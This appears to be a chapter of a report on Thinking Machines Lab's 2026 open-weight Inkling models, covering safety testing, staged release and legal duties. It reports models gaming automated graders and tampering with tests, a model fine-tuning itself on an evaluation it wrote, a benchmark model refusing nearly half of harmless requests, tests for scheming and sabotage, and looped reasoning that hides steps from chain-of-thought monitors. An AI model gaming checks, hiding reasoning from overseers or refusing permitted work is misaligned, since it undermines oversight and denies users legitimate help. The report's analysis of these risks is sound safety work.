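On 11 September 2026 Patel interviewed Schulman together with Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. He asked them to imagine that by 2036 superintelligent AI had not transformed the world, and to name the most likely technical reason. They explained how progress could fall short, without predicting that it would.

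In Schulman's explanation, each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgment or an inability to check its own work, become bottlenecks for its other abilities. Users are amazed at first and decide that AGI has arrived, but after a month or so the model starts to feel dumb. He thought this cycle might repeat more times than people expect, though he could not say how many.

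He gave research as an example. A model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. In a hypothetical case where coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the other 40% takes as long as before, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/100), or about 2.5. Making coding even faster would add almost nothing. Further progress would depend on speeding up the rest of the work, which includes choosing experiments and judging their results.

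Millidge suggested that AI might become extremely good at whatever developers put into a benchmark or training environment, while a gap persisted between those settings and the real world. Schulman agreed that this could happen. Millidge thought it unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces skills that carry over to new situations.

O'Neill looked for the limit in the learning method, asking how far today's recipe, a transformer trained with reinforcement learning, falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. He also described the opposing case for very rapid self-improvement: once an AI agent is even 0.1% better than every human at AI research, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their combined work would overcome any other obstacle. Schulman's point about judgment partly answers this argument, because running more copies will not remove a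 blind spot that they all share.

Some evidence from 2026 fits his account. In *Import AI 467*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a study in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade its work. The model handled the engineering but settled too early on narrow approaches, and the authors rejected both of its papers for lacking any new contribution, though two papers are a small sample. In the same issue, Clark reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Proofs in those fields can be checked, but there is no comparable test of whether a research question is worth asking.

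The same bottleneck matters for alignment. As long as models check their own work poorly, people have to do much of the checking, which slows progress and gives them a chance to notice problems. Models that checked their own work well would make oversight easier if their judgments were honest, but they would also remove one of the limits on self-improvement. Developers could then have less time to find out whether those judgments were trustworthy.

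Senior staff at Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked for a way to gain such time. They are among some 1,300 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that Clark reproduced. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories warn that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

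Schulman similarly told Patel in 2024 that the largest developers would need to agree on limits if AGI came early. But Clark does not name the signatories from Thinking Machines, so his account does not show whether Schulman or Murati signed.

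## Safety testing and staged release of the lab's open-weight models, July to November 2026

On 15 July 2026 the lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, along with its weights. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token, a short fragment of text. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available" and presents it as a good base for customers to fine-tune. The lab released the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July, once it had finished testing the model. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and matches or beats Inkling on reasoning and agentic tasks, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

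These releases gave outsiders their first chance to check the lab's 2025 promise to prevent misuse while leaving users as free as possible.

### How the lab tested Inkling

The lab described three kinds of test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay it published on 31 July, four days after Weng announced her departure.

Thinking Machines Lab's own staff ran the first kind of test, which checked whether the models knew about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Staff also tested everyday misuse, and paired harmful requests with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The lab reported results in line with those of other open-weight models. Such tests allow a fair comparison between models on the same questions, but the lab chose the questions, and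 the tests can miss dangers nobody thought of.

Four outside organizations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the lab's model spec. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as those about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognize a test. Outside testers bring their own methods and have less reason than the lab to want a good result. According to the lab, the four organizations found neither capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models nor, "where relevant", meaningfully weaker safeguards. In the essay, the lab gives no scores and does not say which finding came from which tester.

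For the third kind of test, the lab fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran the CBRN and cyber tests on them. The lab does not count refusals as lasting protection because users can train them away. The altered versions gave no help beyond what existing open models provide. This is the most informative test for an open release because it measures what a model can do without its safeguards. However, training a model to comply mostly exposes capabilities it already has. An attacker might try to add new ones by training it on specialist data, and the lab does not describe a test of that.

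On loss of control, Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities". This reassurance depends on the model being weak, so it will diminish as the lab's models improve.

The card also gives scores on FORTRESS. According to the lab's launch post, copied in traeai's *Inkling* (2026), this benchmark includes both requests for help with weapons and violence and harmless requests that look similar. A model's adversarial score rises as it refuses more of the harmful requests, and its benign score rises as it answers more of the harmless ones.

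| Model | Weights | Adversarial | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling had the highest adversarial score of the six open models on the card, though Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came within half a point. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered almost every harmless request but did badly on the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Inkling on both measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the hardest to misuse but refused nearly half of the harmless requests. On a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, which uses plainly harmful requests, all nine models on the card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

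The lab acknowledges in the card that Inkling sometimes complies when a user makes a harmful request indirectly or through role-play. It advises businesses to add a separate filter, such as Llama Guard, to catch these cases. A filter can protect a company's customers, but a criminal running a private copy would leave it out.

### Reward hacking in the lab's own training

The lab also had to deal with models gaming their graders, a problem Schulman and Weng had studied at OpenAI. While training Inkling with reinforcement learning, it used an automated grader that checked each answer against a list of points a good answer should contain. A model can game such a grader by including many plausible facts, some of which may match the list, so the lab added a second grader that searched the web and penalized claims that did not hold up. For the next generation of models, many coding tasks included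 an AI grader that judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Such a grader could catch a model that tampers with the tests, but the graders are also models and can make mistakes.

In one demonstration at the launch, Inkling fine-tuned itself never to use the letter "e". It generated the training data and the evaluation, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new version of itself. The task was harmless and the result was easy to check, but Inkling had written its own test. Eleven days earlier, Weng had argued on her blog that the evaluator should be outside the loop.

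### The argument for staged release

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* starts with the benefits of openness, which lets people inspect and change a model and keeps expertise from concentrating in a few companies. But nobody can recall published weights, and criminals can use them too. The essay's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to patch flaws first, while attackers could use it against the many unpatched systems. The lab does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

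It therefore recommends that developers assess two things before a release, how dangerous the model is, including without its safeguards, and how well prepared the world is for it. That preparedness can change, so a model that is too risky to publish today may become less risky after software makers have fixed the flaws it can find.

Preparing the world creates a dilemma, because defenders need capable models to build defences, and every widening of access also lets in people who might misuse them. The lab's solution is to open access step by step, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" each time. It describes several kinds of access:

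1. A small group of defenders uses the model on the developer's servers and patches weaknesses before the public can use it.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build protective tools. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internal workings.
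4. The public uses the model under monitoring, which shows the developer what kinds of misuse to expect.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

The lab does not treat these steps as a fixed sequence, and a model need not reach the last one. It also wants to move through them quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model that others have already surpassed.

Tinker provides hosted fine-tuning, which falls between monitored use and open weights. Users can change a model far more by training it than by typing prompts, so they can do more harm with it. But the weights stay on the provider's computers, where the provider can watch for misuse, keep some safeguards in place and cut off a customer. That protection depends on the provider's diligence, and Tinker's terms do not oblige the lab to monitor customers. The lab also has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning,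 because it sells the service.

The essay promised "Tinker safety grants" to fund outside work on defences, and said the lab would launch them shortly.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

The lab also wants to make the models themselves less dangerous. It suspects that dangerous abilities come only partly from general intelligence, though many researchers assume that the two arrive together whatever a developer does. Much of biology, for example, consists of specific findings about protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. If a developer removed those documents before training, the model might stay useful for nearly everything else.

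The essay cites O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and work by Chen and colleagues (2025) as early evidence that filtering works. Removing CBRN documents from training data lowered models' scores on tests of harmful capability and left unrelated abilities intact. This would matter a great deal for open weights, because retraining a model to comply with harmful requests cannot bring out knowledge it never had.

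The lab acknowledges that a capable model might work out the filtered-out knowledge for itself, and that dangerous science may be too hard to separate from ordinary science. A model with search tools could also look up what it does not know. The lab says that one of its later models, Inkling 2 Mini, makes up for its limited factual knowledge by searching efficiently. Filtering also seems less promising for cyberattacks, which draw on the same programming skills that customers pay for. The Inkling model card says only that data processing "may include" filtering for safety, so it does not show that the lab used this method on Inkling.

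### The standard for release

The lab published Inkling's weights because it judged that doing so was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open models. Another open model gives people little new capability if they can already download an equally capable one.

This reasoning works less well if every developer follows it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last, too small an increase for anyone to call material. After ten releases the danger has grown by 63%, and nobody has broken the rule. A careless release also lets other developers release more dangerous models, because it becomes part of what "already exists". A fixed limit on what any open model may help with would not loosen with each release, but it would prevent little harm if only one developer observed it.

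The lab partly accepts the objection. It calls parity with existing models "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its customizability or its accessibility made harm easier. It expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, but does not say at what point or what standard would then apply.

The essay promised a more detailed framework that would include criteria for access and "stop conditions", meaning findings that would halt a release. In November the lab still cited the July essay as its approach, which suggests that it had not yet published the framework.

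Outsiders also need enough information to judge whether a model meets the standard. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and saw "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document about training data (*Inkling*, 2026). The criticism is fair on safety, because the card gives no scores for the CBRN and cyber tests, on which the decision to release was largely based. The essay later named the testers and explained the methods, but added no scores. A developer may have good reason to keep some details of weapons tests private, but overall scores compared with other models would reveal little.

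*Inkling* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, rated the training-data document more favorably, giving it a C+ for both transparency and usefulness. The document lost points mainly because Thinking Machines gave general descriptions where the template encourages detail.

In its launch post, the lab called the model spec it used to train Inkling "internal". It had promised in 2025 to share model specs with alignment researchers, but apparently had not shared this one when it published the post.

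### Inkling 2 Small

The lab launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November and used the staged approach more fully than before. The model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Customers could use and fine-tune it on Tinker from the first day, but could not download it or their own modified versions. The lab planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers finished.

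This order let the lab correct or withdraw the model if the testers found something serious. But a week gives little time for the other aims of staging that the essay listed, such as letting defenders prepare and learning from real misuse. By naming the week in advance, the lab also signalled that it expected the model to pass.

The comparison with existing models also becomes harder to make as the lab catches up. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on a broad index of capability, up 18 points from Inkling-Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Once downloadable, it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Chinese open models still beat it on some tests, such as the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 77.0% and Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1%. The lab could therefore still point to comparable models that anyone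 can download, but to fewer than in July.

Artificial Analysis measured how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining when they do not have the right one. The rate fell from 61% for Inkling-Small to 27% for the newer model, which answered only slightly more questions correctly but declined to answer more often.

### Inkling 2 Mini and reasoning that nobody can read

On 20 November the lab released Inkling 2 Mini, this time with open weights from the first day. The model is weaker, scoring 20 on the same index in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), but much easier to run. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips, whereas Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes and works offline on a laptop. Accessibility was one of the factors in the lab's release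 standard, and Inkling 2 Mini is more accessible than its predecessors. Its model card reports internal safety tests, according to TrustList's product listing *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

The design also raises the safety question of whether long reasoning will show up in the model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues expected it to, because an ordinary transformer can carry a late result back to an earlier layer only through written text. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times for every token, so each token goes through 48 steps. The output of the middle layers returns to the start of the loop as numbers, not text, so the model can reason for longer before it has to write.

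To measure the effect, the lab trained a research model that can run with different numbers of loops, and released that too. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports four findings:

- With one pass, the model could do tasks of up to about 16 seconds without writing any reasoning. With three passes this rose to 37 seconds. Such "time horizons" usually refer to how long the task would take a person.
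- On a test of step-by-step reasoning, results kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as the model had used in training.
- The chain of thought got shorter as loops increased, but stayed legible.
- The model showed no upward trend in sabotage on agentic tests as loops increased.

Thirty-seven seconds is far too short to plan a serious cyberattack, so the immediate risk looks small. The increase is more worrying, because three passes more than doubled the hidden reasoning in a small model, and the lab did not test how the effect grows in a large one. The result with ten loops also suggests that users could increase hidden reasoning further without retraining the research model.

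A short chain of thought can be readable and still not be enough to monitor the model, because it can leave out steps that the model now carries out inside the loop. The sabotage result is reassuring about this model, but a weak model may lack the skill to sabotage anything well, however many loops it runs.

Inkling had already shown a milder version of the problem. During its reinforcement learning, the chain of thought lost articles and connecting words, so that "We need to understand" became "We need determine". The lab had not intended this change. It attributes the change to pressure for efficiency and says the text remained comprehensible.

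Korbak and colleagues had warned about both developments. The lab followed their advice to measure monitorability and publish the results for Inkling 2 Mini, and it gave other researchers a model they could use to repeat the work. It also chose a looped design, which makes monitoring harder in principle, to get more reasoning out of a model small enough for a laptop.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computation in training to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The lab has not published a figure for Inkling, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and the lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens:

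6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling's estimated total exceeds that threshold by less than the estimate's likely error. If the presumption applies, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, although the developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. Below the threshold, open models are exempt from most of the Act's documentation rules, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

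SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about nine times the estimate for Inkling, so Inkling alone would not bring the lab under the law. But the law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, and the lab was already training more powerful successors in July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Developers covered by the law must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is close to what the lab has promised to do voluntarily.
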